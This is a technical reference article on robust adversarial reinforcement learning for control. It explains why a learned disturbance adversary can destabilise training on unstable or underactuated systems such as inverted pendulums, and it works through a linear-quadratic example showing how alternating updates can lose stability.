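# How a strong learned adversary destabilises reinforcement-learning training, and what robustness costs in convergence

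## What adversarial disturbance training is

Adversarial disturbance training is a way of making a learned controller robust by training two policies together in a simulator. The protagonist learns a control task, such as balancing a pole or walking, while the adversary learns to push the machine so that the protagonist fails. Only the protagonist is used after training. The hope is that a controller trained against deliberate interference will also cope with accidental disturbances, such as a heavier load or a slippery floor. The best-known scheme, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), dates from 2017. Its weakness is that the adversary may learn to disrupt the protagonist before the protagonist learns its task. A walker that is knocked over in every episode has little chance of learning to walk.

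### Policies, returns and the reality gap

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. For a robot, the state might be joint angles and velocities, and the action might be a set of motor torques. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network that outputs probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, though many algorithms give later rewards less weight. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

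Policy gradient methods run the current policy for a batch of episodes, use them to estimate which change in the network's parameters would raise the expected return fastest, and move the parameters a little in that direction. Actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. In many algorithms the expectation comes from a critic, another network that estimates future return. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines this quantity as the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. Such estimates are only as good as the episodes used to make them. If a walker falls in the first half second of every episode, the episodes provide little data about walking.

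Real robots are slow, expensive and breakable, so most of this training happens in simulation. Simulators are wrong in places, and the resulting drop in performance is usually called the reality gap. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a walking policy that trains on carpet and then has to walk on ice. Training across the range of every quantity that might differ would require a complete list of those quantities, which they consider infeasible. They start instead from the observation that a modelling error affects motion much as an extra force would. If the floor has more friction than the simulator assumed, the feet behave as though something pushed against them. A torso heavier than its model accelerates less than predicted, as though something held it back. They hypothesise that a policy robust to all disturbances will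 also be robust to these modelling errors.

Trying every possible force is infeasible, since there may be even more possible disturbances than possible actions. Adversarial disturbance training therefore trains a second policy, the adversary, to find forces that reduce the agent's performance.

### The origin in H-infinity control

Morimoto and Doya brought the same observation into reinforcement learning much earlier in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared first as a conference paper and then in a journal in 2005. They took it from control engineering, where two decades of work on model errors had led to H-infinity control.

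The theory treats a modelling error as part of a feedback loop. When the controlled system deviates (the pole leans), the error turns that deviation into a disturbance that acts on the system again. Such a disturbance can be strongly correlated, so the standard assumption of Gaussian noise may fail. The designer therefore plans for the worst case, using the disturbance gain, also called the H-infinity norm. This is the largest possible ratio of output to disturbance, with each signal measured by the square root of its energy (the squared signal, summed over time). If the gain is at most γ, the attenuation level, then by the small-gain theorem the loop stays stable for every stable modelling error whose own gain is below 1/γ. A smaller γ demands more robustness, so lowering γ from 2 to 0.5 raises the limit on the error's gain from 0.5 to 2.

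Finding such a controller amounts to solving a game in which one player chooses control inputs and the other chooses disturbances. The controller tries to minimise the energy of the deviation minus γ² times the energy of the disturbance, while the disturber tries to maximise it. The disturber therefore benefits from a disturbance only if each unit of its energy causes more than γ² units of deviation energy. When γ is small, disturbances are penalised only lightly. The problem of an overpowering adversary is as old as the method, since Morimoto and Doya already note that no suitable policy can be found if γ is too small.

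Their own scheme had an actor (the protagonist), a disturber (the adversary) and a critic. On a pendulum linearised around its upright position, the learned value function matched the analytic solution from H-infinity theory, and both learned policies came close to the theoretical ones. For the full swing-up task, they trained one robust and one standard controller on a pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. The standard controller needed fewer swings under these conditions, but when they raised the mass to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, only the robust one still got the pendulum upright. In the linear test, they began learning from a controller designed in advance to stabilise the pendulum, a precaution that the later RARL method omits.

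### The zero-sum Markov game

A zero-sum Markov game puts the contest in exact form. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the present state and both actions, and a reward function. At each step both players observe the state. The protagonist draws an action from its policy μ and the adversary draws one from its policy ν. The simulator moves to the next state, the protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. Write R(μ, ν) for the protagonist's expected return. The protagonist's problem is then

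max over μ of [ min over ν of R(μ, ν) ],

that is, to find the policy with the highest return when the adversary answers with whatever hurts that policy most.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies (μ\*, ν\*) from which neither player gains by changing alone:

R(μ, ν\*) ≤ R(μ\*, ν\*) ≤ R(μ\*, ν) for every μ and ν.

The right-hand inequality matters most to an engineer. It means that the protagonist's return against any other adversary the game allows is at least as high as its return against ν\*. At an equilibrium, taking the maximum or the minimum first also gives the same value.

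The guarantee that an equilibrium exists may be of limited use in practice. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states it for games with finitely many states and actions, whereas robots have continuous ones. The paper also cites earlier work showing that the objective is generally neither convex for one player nor concave for the other, so a local improvement may not lead towards an equilibrium. Even where an equilibrium exists, two policies that learn step by step may never reach it.

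### The RARL loop

Solving the game exactly would take computation that grows exponentially with the number of available actions. Pinto and colleagues avoid this by training the players in turn:

1. Give both policies random initial parameters.
2. Run a batch of episodes in which both players act. Keep the states, the protagonist's actions and the protagonist's rewards, and use them to update the protagonist while the adversary's parameters stay fixed. Repeat this N_μ times, with new episodes each time.
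3. Run further episodes with the updated protagonist. Keep the states, the adversary's actions and the adversary's rewards, and use them to update the adversary while the protagonist's parameters stay fixed. Repeat this N_ν times.
4. Go back to step 2, until the loop has run N_iter times.

While the adversary's policy is fixed, the protagonist faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the pushes are part of the physics. Each update to the adversary changes those physics. Schott and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with joint training to these shifting conditions, and they compare it with generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates data and trains against another that tries to distinguish it from real data.

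The simulator enforces the bound on the adversary, which does not appear in the update steps. In the 2017 scheme, the adversary applies forces to chosen points of the body, and the bound limits how large those forces can be (later variants let the adversary alter the protagonist's own actions instead). As the bound rises, the minimum in the game's objective is therefore taken over a set that includes more dangerous adversaries. When the bound is zero, training is ordinary reinforcement learning.

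Pinto and colleagues, who invented the scheme, relate the bound to conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction α of cases. A stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller α, so the protagonist trains for rarer and worse conditions. In the same passage they identify the scheme's main failure, warning that very large forces bias the sampling and make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always keep the protagonist from achieving the task.

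H-infinity control penalises disturbances of every size, whereas RARL only limits the adversary's force. Below that limit, the adversary's reward does not penalise a hard push more than a gentle one. The experimenter also fixes N_μ and N_ν in advance, and the training loop never compares the two players' progress, so the schedule stays the same even if the adversary gets far ahead.

### The experiments of 2017

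Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and the conference version of their paper adds a sixth, a four-legged robot called Ant. The baseline was trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far a single update can move the policy. RARL also used TRPO to train both players, each a small network with two hidden layers. Training ran for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks, with 50 random seeds per task. The returns below are the mean and standard deviation for the best policy each method found.

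| Task | Protagonist controls | Adversary pushes on | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | one force on the cart | the pendulum's centre | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 joints | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 2 joints | the body's centre | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3 joints | the foot | 3614 ± 2.16 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | 6 joints | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |
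| Ant | 8 joints | all four feet | 5299 ± 91 | 5482 ± 28 |

RARL's best policy earned about 7% more than the baseline's on HalfCheetah, 8% more on Walker2d and 3% more on Ant, but around 1% less on Swimmer and Hopper (percentages calculated from the table). These results only partly support the abstract's claim that RARL outperforms the baseline even with no adversary present. The learning curves support it better, because RARL's mean return over all 50 seeds is higher on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d.

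The robustness tests favoured RARL more clearly. Pinto and colleagues froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it, and in separate tests they changed the robot's mass or the ground friction. The RARL policies performed better in all these tests, while the baseline's return fell significantly when friction differed from its training value. The adversaries had also learned to exploit the mechanics of the task. When the cart was still and the pole was already leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to save the pole and risked running out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the protagonist could have slowed the cart.

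Pinto and colleagues also claimed that the adversary improves training stability, meaning that the result depends less on the random seed. They wrote that for hard tasks such as Walker2d, only a small fraction of ordinary training runs leads to a stable walk. They sorted the 50 runs of each method by final return and found significant gains for RARL on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper.

### The later finding

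Three years later, Zhang, Hu and Başar reported in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that the same alternating scheme can easily destabilise a system with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, one of the simplest settings in continuous control. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* had promised better stability in its abstract, but *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) described the training of such objectives as "an open and critical challenge". By 2023 the instability was part of the standard account of RARL, as in the literature review of *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023). In September 2026, Wu and colleagues wrote that existing approaches frequently suffer from unstable optimisation.

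The two findings conflict less than their wording suggests. Pinto and colleagues compared final returns across seeds, on particular tasks and with particular limits on the adversary's force. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the procedure keeps a system stable from a given starting policy, and found starting policies from which it does not. Fifty runs on a simulated walker cannot rule out such policies, and a linear counterexample does not show how common they are on a walker. Adding an adversary therefore makes training more stable in some cases but not in general, depending at least on the adversary's strength and the protagonist's starting policy.

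### Four kinds of failure

Part of the confusion arises because authors use "unstable" for several quite different events. The following sections distinguish four of them.

The physical system can become unstable, meaning that the pole falls over or, in a linear model, the state grows without limit. This instability depends on the machine and the two policies acting on it, and it can occur while every network parameter stays small. Zhang and colleagues point out that the cost to be minimised is then not well defined, so learning cannot proceed. In a simulator that ends the episode at a fall, the return stays finite and training continues on very short episodes.

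The parameters can diverge, meaning that the weights of a network or the gains of a linear controller grow with each update until they are meaningless. An unstable machine can cause this, because huge costs tend to produce huge gradients. Too large a step size can also cause it, even when the machine is stable.

The players can cycle, with each adapting to the other's latest change, so no pair of policies lasts. The parameters stay within limits and the robot may even stay on its feet, but the return goes up and down without a lasting trend. Zhang and colleagues note a known result from game theory that play does not always converge when each player repeatedly switches to the best response to the other's current policy.

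Training can also converge to a poor policy. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, by Zhai, Luo and colleagues, lists this outcome, a suboptimal local solution, separately from non-convergence. Sometimes the protagonist has never learned the task, and its low return reveals the failure. The failure is harder to detect when the protagonist has learned to beat only its own adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) tests for this by swapping adversaries between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Protagonists trained against a single adversary earned high returns against their own but did very badly against the adversary from any other seed, while protagonists trained against three adversaries held up under the swap. The return at the end of training, which most experimenters would report, had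 looked fine in both cases.

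## Why unstable and underactuated systems favour the adversary

An upright pole falls over by itself, so a policy needs to learn little to topple it but must react correctly many times a second to keep it up. Zhai and colleagues (2022) claim more generally that on an underactuated or unstable system, an adversary learns its policy significantly faster than a protagonist learns a stable one. They attribute the instability of adversarial disturbance training on such systems to this difference, and give the example of a double pendulum, where a disturbance on the arm easily upsets the balance. Lee and Lee (2026), who cite Zhai and colleagues, also write in *Taming the Adversary* that the adversary can converge faster than the protagonist and then produce overly aggressive disturbances.

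Missing actuators, instability and weak motors each help the adversary in a different way, and a machine can have any one of them without the others.

### Underactuation, instability and control authority

A system is underactuated if it has fewer independent actuators than degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). A pole on a cart has two degrees of freedom, the cart's position and the pole's angle, but only one motor, which drives the cart. The Farama Foundation's *Inverted Double Pendulum*, a standard simulated task, puts a second pole on top of the first, which adds a third degree of freedom but no motor. Cars are also underactuated, because their wheels prevent them from moving sideways. A factory arm, by contrast, has a large motor at every joint. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) argues that many robots still move far too conservatively, in some cases because their control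 technology matured on such arms.

A system is open-loop unstable if a small deviation from rest grows when the controller does nothing. This is a separate property from underactuation. A parked car is underactuated but stable, while an upright pole with a motor at its pivot is fully actuated but falls without control. The cart and pole is equally underactuated whether the pole stands above the cart or hangs below it, because the motor and the degrees of freedom are the same. But when the pole hangs, friction brings it back to rest after a nudge.

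Control authority is the force the actuators can produce relative to the force the task demands. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, counts torque limits as another source of underactuation. Keeping limited authority separate from underactuation is clearer here, because an adversary can use up a motor's authority without changing the number of actuators.

Underactuation helps the adversary because it can push on parts of the system that the protagonist has no motor to control directly. On a factory arm with strong motors, the protagonist can cancel a push at any joint with an equal and opposite torque. On the cart, the adversary pushes the pole, but the protagonist can only move the cart. Suppose the pole is about a metre long and a steady push gives it an angular acceleration of 0.5 radians per second squared. To hold the pole exactly upright, the cart must accelerate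 at about 0.5 metres per second squared, which uses up a metre of track in two seconds (calculated for this reference). The protagonist can stop the cart only if the pole leans slightly into the push, so that gravity balances the push. To tilt the pole that way, the cart must first accelerate even harder in the direction of the push.

### How far the pole can lean before it is lost

The next calculation, also made for this reference, shows how instability and limited authority combine. It ignores the cart's position and treats the pole only near upright, where its motion is approximately

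θ'' = ω²θ − u + w, with |u| ≤ U and |w| ≤ W.

Here θ is the lean in radians and ω² measures how strongly gravity pulls a leaning pole further over. The protagonist chooses the correction u and the adversary chooses the push w, both as angular accelerations. Since u and w enter the equation in the same way, the model leaves out the effect of underactuation.

The motion has one part that dies out and one part that grows. The growing part is z = θ + θ'/ω, which equals the lean when the pole is momentarily still and is larger when the pole is already falling. Differentiating z and substituting the equation above gives

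z' = ωz + (w − u)/ω.

Suppose z is positive. The protagonist can do no better than u = U, and the adversary can do no worse than w = W. Then z shrinks only if ωz is smaller than (U − W)/ω. The same argument holds for a lean to the other side, so the pole is recoverable against the worst push only if

|z| < (U − W)/ω².

Outside this range, no policy can keep the pole from falling if the adversary keeps pushing at full strength. The table uses U = 3 and ω² = 10, which corresponds to a pole about a metre long with its weight at the tip. The last column assumes that z starts at 0.01, the protagonist does nothing and the adversary pushes at its limit.

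| Adversary's limit W | Largest recoverable z | Time until the pole is beyond recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.08 s |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.51 s |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 s |
| 2.7 | 0.03 | 0.02 s |
| 3.0 | 0 | at once |

The adversary's push shrinks the range of recoverable states and also drives the pole out of that range faster. With no control, z takes 1.08 seconds to grow from 0.01 to 0.3 undisturbed, but only 0.56 seconds under a push of 0.5, which is a sixth of the protagonist's limit. The pole becomes unrecoverable slightly before then, because the push lowers the largest recoverable z from 0.3 to 0.25. When the adversary's limit W equals the protagonist's limit U, the adversary can prevent recovery from even the slightest lean.

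The damage a push does depends heavily on the state. Rearranging the formula shows that recovery is impossible if the push is stronger than U − ω²|z|. At z = 0.05 the adversary needs a push of more than 2.5, but at z = 0.25 anything above 0.5 is enough. A weak adversary can therefore make recovery impossible by pushing when the pole is already leaning. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect on a simulated walker when they compared three ways of adapting the adversary's strength to the current risk. Stronger attacks in high-risk states severely destabilised training and lowered the final performance.

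### What each player has to learn

In the pole model, the best attack is to push at full force in the direction of z, which is usually the way the pole leans. The adversary that Pinto and colleagues trained on the simulated cart learned much the same rule. The best defence in the model is to push at full force the other way. The two ideal policies are therefore equally complicated, but imperfect versions of them differ in how much they achieve.

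Suppose the protagonist uses a feedback law that responds to both lean and speed, u = Kθ + Dθ'. As long as neither player reaches its limit, the pole is stable only if K > ω² and D > 0. If ω² = 10 and K = 8, the protagonist pushes in the right direction at every lean, but this only slows the fall. An adversary that responds with w = aθ + bθ' needs to break only one of the two conditions, so it destabilises the pole if a > K − ω² or b > D. Until the protagonist finds a stabilising policy, the pole falls even if the adversary has learned nothing.

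When the pole hangs down, the roles reverse, so the adversary needs a feedback law and the protagonist can begin by doing nothing. Gravity now pulls the pole back to rest, and the equation becomes θ'' = −ω²θ − u + w. If the pole starts at rest and the protagonist does nothing, a constant push of 0.5 swings it no further than 0.10 radians. To reach 0.3 radians, the adversary must reverse its push at the end of every swing. Even with perfect timing and no friction, this takes three half-swings, or about 3 seconds. The motor and the degrees of freedom are the same in both positions, so the adversary's advantage in this example comes from instability, not from the missing actuator.

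Legged robots seem to lie in between. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Pinto and colleagues saw the adversary push horizontally against the motion while the robot was in the air, and push upward to reduce friction while the foot was on the ground. An attack that depends on the phase of the hop is harder to discover than pushing a leaning pole, and an adversary can hardly find it before the robot has learned to hop.

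### How many samples a stabilising policy needs

In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) studied the protagonist's half of the problem, without an adversary. They asked how much data a learner needs to find a stabilising controller for an unknown linear system. Their first example has two states, and the input acts directly on only one. The input affects the other state only through a coupling coefficient α, so the learner must know the sign of α to push in the right direction. The number of samples needed to learn the sign grows without limit as α approaches zero.

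A long chain of indirectly controlled states can make a system hard to learn even when the couplings cannot be arbitrarily weak. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that for some classes of such systems, the number of samples any algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of states. An earlier paper, *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021), had already established exponential growth for identifying a system from data, even when the system is robustly controllable.

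Tsiamis and colleagues call a system underactuated if it has fewer inputs than states. This is broader than the mechanical definition. Each degree of freedom contributes two states, a position and a velocity, so even a factory arm with a motor at every joint counts as underactuated. Their controllability index, the number of time steps the inputs need to influence every state independently, is a better guide to the difficulty. Under some further assumptions, they prove that the number of samples needed grows at most exponentially with this index. By this measure, missing actuators make stabilisation harder to learn. The index is 2 for a fully actuated arm with any number of joints, but 4 for one pole on a cart and 6 for two poles (both calculated for this reference from the linearised systems).

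To simplify the theory, Tsiamis and colleagues assume that the undisturbed state does not grow exponentially, which excludes an upright pole. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, extended the result to unstable systems. They construct two systems that differ in a single number. As the number of states n rises, this difference shrinks exponentially, yet no single linear feedback controller of the kind they study stabilises both systems. The learner therefore has to collect enough data to tell them apart, and the number of samples it needs grows at least in proportion to

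((r − 1)/2v)²ⁿ,

where r > 1 is the factor by which the unstable state grows at each step and v, which must be smaller than (r − 1)/2, is the strength of the coupling between neighbouring states. With r = 3 and v = 0.5, each additional state quadruples the minimum (calculated for this reference). Zeng and colleagues also ran simulations in which the learner had to estimate only one unknown number. For each system size they looked for the shortest run of data that gave a stabilising controller in at least 90% of 200 experiments, and this length grew exponentially too.

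These results support the part of Zhai and colleagues' argument about the protagonist. But they apply to the worst system in a class, and a cart with one pole has only four states, so exponential growth with the number of states can explain little about it. The results also give no estimate of how long an adversary would take to learn to destabilise the same systems.

### Impossible tasks and tasks that are merely unlearned

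If the protagonist's return stays low, either no policy could have done better or the learner has not found one that would. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases. Perturbations that are too strong may make the agent fail so consistently that it loses the feedback it needs to improve, or keep it trapped in a poor region of the state space. Some attacks make the task unsolvable even for an optimal policy adapted to them.

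They illustrate this with a narrow bridge. If the agent can reach its goal by another route without losing much reward, it learns from attacks near the bridge to stay away. If it has to cross, the same attacks may make crossing virtually impossible, even with unlimited training. A balancing robot is always in the second situation, because every route to its goal passes through the unstable region.

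In a small grid world, Schott and colleagues also ran robust value iteration, an algorithm that calculates the best policy against worst-case changes to the environment. When they allowed large changes, the policy became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. The algorithm uses a model of the environment instead of learning from trial and error, so too little training cannot explain the result.

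In the pole model, the task becomes impossible at W = U. At W = 2.7 it is still possible in principle, but a protagonist that does nothing loses the pole within 0.02 seconds. The controllers in Lee and Lee's simulated single-pole task act only once every 0.04 seconds. A protagonist acting at that rate would need to choose well at its first step, and an untrained one will seldom choose well for long enough to learn from success.

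Even a weak adversary shortens the early episodes. In the standard task, an episode lasts 1,000 steps by default but ends as soon as the pole leans more than 0.2 radians (Farama Foundation, *Inverted Pendulum*). In the pole model, an idle protagonist that starts at rest with a lean of 0.01 radians reaches that limit after about 29 steps of 0.04 seconds. A push of 0.5 reduces this to 17 steps, and a push of 2.7 reduces it to 9 (calculated for this reference). The task is still learnable in principle at all three strengths, but each early episode yields less data.

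An experimenter could tell the two cases apart by designing a controller with full knowledge of the simulator, freezing it, and training an adversary against it at the same bound. If the controller survives a thorough search for attacks, the task is probably still possible and joint training failed to learn it. If the controller fails, the result is less clear, because a better one might exist.

### The force-limit sweep

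Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of the adversary's strength. They trained controllers with RARL on four simulated tasks, using seven random seeds and upper limits on the adversary's force between 1.3 and 5.8. They then tested the controllers on 100 combinations of masses for two parts of each robot, with each mass ranging from a tenth of its original value to about twice the original. A controller passed a combination if it failed in less than 2% of the test episodes. The final score therefore measures how well a controller copes with changed masses, not how well it resists the adversary it trained against.

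| Task | RARL as the force limit rises | Zhai and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum and InvertedDoublePendulum | performance falls rapidly beyond a certain limit | both systems are sensitive to disturbances, so a powerful adversary can always prevent success |
| HalfCheetah | no significant effect | the robot has a larger stability margin |
| Hopper | performance fluctuates greatly | forward pushes cause more failures than backward ones, so a higher limit does not always produce a stronger adversary |

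On the two pendulums, RARL could no longer learn a stable policy when the limit on the adversary's strength was high. Adding the dissipation constraint that Zhai and colleagues propose made the same training work against stronger adversaries.

How readily a machine falls seems to predict the damage better than how many actuators it lacks, a distinction the original claim makes less clearly. HalfCheetah has six motors for nine degrees of freedom, because no motor acts directly on the position or tilt of its torso. It therefore lacks three actuators and the single pendulum lacks only one (counted for this reference), yet the pendulum was the system on which training collapsed. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, and the same force has a different effect on a light pole than on a heavier robot.

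The strength of the motors suggests that the collapse was more likely a failure to learn than a loss of control authority, although Zhai and colleagues explain it by saying that the adversary can always prevent success. In the current versions of the two pendulum tasks, whose settings Lee and Lee list, the cart's motor can exert up to 300 newtons with one pole and 500 newtons with two (the action limit multiplied by the motor's gear ratio). If the older versions used similar motors and the adversary's limits are also in newtons, even the strongest adversary had less than a fiftieth of the motor's force. The comparison is rough, because the adversary pushes the pole and the motor pushes the cart, which soon runs out of track.

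### Whether the adversary really learns faster

The main text of Zhai and colleagues' paper reports success rates at the end of training, after every method had used the same number of simulation steps. They did not directly measure the difference in learning speed between the adversary and the protagonist. A collapse at high force limits could occur because the adversary learned faster, or because the protagonist's task became harder while both players learned equally fast. Lee and Lee do not measure learning speed either, although they also find that regulating the adversary helps more on the double pendulum than on the single one.

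Training can suffer even without a fast-learning adversary. Zhai and colleagues also trained controllers with random changes to the robots' masses and no adversary, and on the double pendulum this did worse than ordinary training. They attribute this to random masses sometimes producing a top-heavy pendulum, which is even harder to stabilise. Since there was no adversary, the difficulty must have come from the task itself.

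*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (October 2026) trains a landing policy without disturbances, then with random ones, and finally against an adversary. The paper reports that the adversary, which began training against a frozen policy, found disturbances that significantly degraded the policy's performance, although they were no larger than the random ones it had already learned to handle. The policy then learned to counter them. Because the policy was frozen at first, the adversary would have gained an early lead however fast it learned. The experiment does show that a policy can overcome such a lead when it has already learned its task.

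A direct test would compare how quickly the protagonist and the adversary learn. It would count the samples a protagonist needs to balance for a full episode without an adversary, then the samples an adversary needs to make that trained protagonist fall in most episodes. Repeating this on stable and unstable systems, with forces scaled to each machine, would show whether the gap widens with instability. The result would still depend on the bound on the adversary's force, since a sufficiently strong adversary can succeed with almost any policy.

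Adversaries can also dominate in systems that are in no danger of falling over. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes a wind farm whose controller steers the turbines to raise their total power while an adversary corrupts the sensor readings. When they trained together through self-play, the adversary appeared to end up dominating the controller. Successful attacks did less harm than on a pendulum, though. In four cases, adversaries misled another of the paper's controllers so badly that steering brought almost no benefit, but the farm still produced about as much power as it would have without steering.

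## How alternating updates can make a linear system unstable

In the pole example, the adversary benefited from the protagonist's limited motor. Zhang and colleagues removed that limit in their 2020 study of RARL, where the protagonist can apply any control to a linear system. Both players also use exact gradients, so there is no sampling error. Alternating updates still made the system unstable from starting policies that looked reasonable. Their example has a single state variable, so readers can check most of what goes wrong by hand.

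### The linear-quadratic game

At each time step, the state x changes to

x′ = Ax + Bu + Cw,

where u is the protagonist's control and w is the adversary's disturbance. With one state variable, each step costs

Qx² + R_u u² − R_w w².

The protagonist minimises the sum of these costs over all time and the adversary maximises it. The first term penalises deviation from rest, and the second penalises control effort. The third penalises the adversary for disturbing the system, and because the game is zero-sum, it lowers the protagonist's cost by the same amount. R_w plays the role of γ² in H-infinity control.

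Under standard assumptions the game has an equilibrium in which both policies are linear, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so training only has to find the gains K and L. With these policies the state is multiplied at every step by the loop factor

a = A − BK − CL.

If |a| < 1, the state dies out. The costs then form a geometric series, and for a starting state with x² = 1 they add up to

J(K, L) = (Q + R_uK² − R_wL²) / (1 − a²).

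If |a| ≥ 1, the state does not decay to zero and the series generally has no finite sum. Without a finite cost, the players have no gradient to follow, so training stops.

Their example uses A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = R_u = 1 and R_w = 2.0736. Without control, the state is multiplied by 2.7 at every step. The protagonist's input has three times the effect of an equally large disturbance, so the adversary is the weaker player. The equilibrium is K\* = −5.4957 and L\* = 0.8834. Zhang and colleagues give these numbers, the starting policies and step sizes of their runs, and the adversary's reply of −2.5606 below. The other figures for this system were calculated for this report.

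J is neither convex in K nor concave in L, so a point where both gradients vanish could in principle be a poor place to stop. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, showed that in these games such a stationary point is nevertheless an equilibrium. In the example, both gradients vanish only if

K = BPa/R_u and L = −CPa/R_w,

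where P is the value of J at that point. Substituting these into the formula for J leaves a quadratic equation for P with the roots 33.97 and −0.15. The negative root gives a loop factor of 2.78, which is unstable, so the equilibrium is the only stationary point in the stable region. Training that settles there has therefore found the right answer. The danger is that it leaves the stable region first.

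### How the adversary drives a stable loop unstable

Zhang and colleagues start one run at K = −4.6 and L = 0. The undisturbed loop factor is 0.63, so the state shrinks by more than a third at every step, and the controller would pass a test without disturbances. They then hold K fixed and improve the adversary, which changes the loop factor to 0.63 + 0.15L.

| Adversary's gain L | Loop factor a | Cost J |
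|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 103 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 513 |
| 2.46 | 0.999 | 4,808 |

The cost keeps rising towards infinity as L approaches 2.47, where the loop factor reaches 1, so the adversary has no best reply at which to stop. A smaller step size only delays L's crossing into the unstable region. Zhang and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, and L still moved straight towards that region.

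Beyond that point the formula for J gives misleading values. At L = 2.6 the state grows by 2% per step and the true cost is infinite, but the formula gives −202. At L ≈ 3.27 the state grows by 12% per step, yet the adversary's charge cancels the protagonist's costs at every step, so the true total is zero. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) warns of this problem in general. In the standard one-player problem, the cost goes to infinity as a policy approaches the edge of stability, which keeps small descent steps within the stable region. In the game, the cost can stay finite at the edge or even beyond it, so a low cost is not evidence that the system is stable.

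### How the protagonist comes to profit from instability

The alternating scheme still fails from a more cautious start. At K = −6.6 the undisturbed loop factor is −0.27, so the protagonist overcorrects slightly and the state changes sign at every step. Here the adversary does have a best reply, L = −2.5606, which raises the cost from 48.1 to 54.1 and leaves the loop stable. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary find this reply within 100 updates, then held it fixed while they improved the protagonist.

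| Protagonist's gain K, with L fixed at −2.5606 | Loop factor a | Cost J |
|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | −0.65 | 54.1 |
| −5.5 | −0.16 | 18.1 |
| −4 | 0.52 | 4.6 |
| −3 | 0.97 | −53.7 |
| −2.93 | 0.997 | −775 |

The protagonist's gain K passes very close to its equilibrium and keeps moving, because L has the wrong value and the cost is still falling. The cost falls without limit as K approaches −2.92, where the loop again becomes unstable.

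The credit for disturbances causes the instability. The fixed adversary applies w = 2.5606x whatever the protagonist does, so the protagonist receives a credit of 13.60 for every unit of x². Its own cost per unit of x² is 1 + K², which drops below 13.60 once K rises above −3.55. Above that value, a larger state lowers the protagonist's net cost. The protagonist gains most by letting the state persist for as long as possible, so a policy trained to bring the system to rest now keeps it moving.

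In these runs, each player correctly improves its policy against a fixed opponent, and the step size again does not change the eventual outcome. The tables also show why J cannot be convex or concave, because on a bounded interval a convex function cannot fall to minus infinity and a concave one cannot rise to plus infinity.

The two runs apply only partly to the original RARL scheme. The failure at K = −6.6 requires a penalty on disturbances, which RARL does not have. The failure at K = −4.6 requires an adversary whose disturbance can grow with the state. If a simulator capped the disturbance at size W, the controller K = −4.6 would keep the state within about 0.41W of rest in the long run. This bound assumes that the protagonist has unlimited control, which is not true for the pole on a cart.

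### The robust-stability condition

The controllers K = −4.6 and K = −6.6 both stabilise the undisturbed system, but only K = −6.6 leaves the adversary with a finite best reply. Zhang and colleagues define the difference through a Riccati equation, which determines the worst-case cost P of a fixed K. With one state variable it reads

P = Q + R_uK² + (A − BK)²P̃, with P̃ = P / (1 − C²P/R_w).

P̃ is larger than P because it includes the damage the adversary can do at the next step. A controller satisfies the robust-stability condition if it stabilises the undisturbed system and this equation has a solution P ≥ 0 with C²P < R_w. The adversary then has a unique best reply among those that keep the loop stable, and that reply gives a finite cost. The solution is P = 54.1 at K = −6.6, but the equation has no real solution at K = −4.6.

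A simpler argument gives the same test for one state variable. To bring the loop to the edge of stability, the adversary needs a gain of

|L| = (1 − |A − BK|) / |C|.

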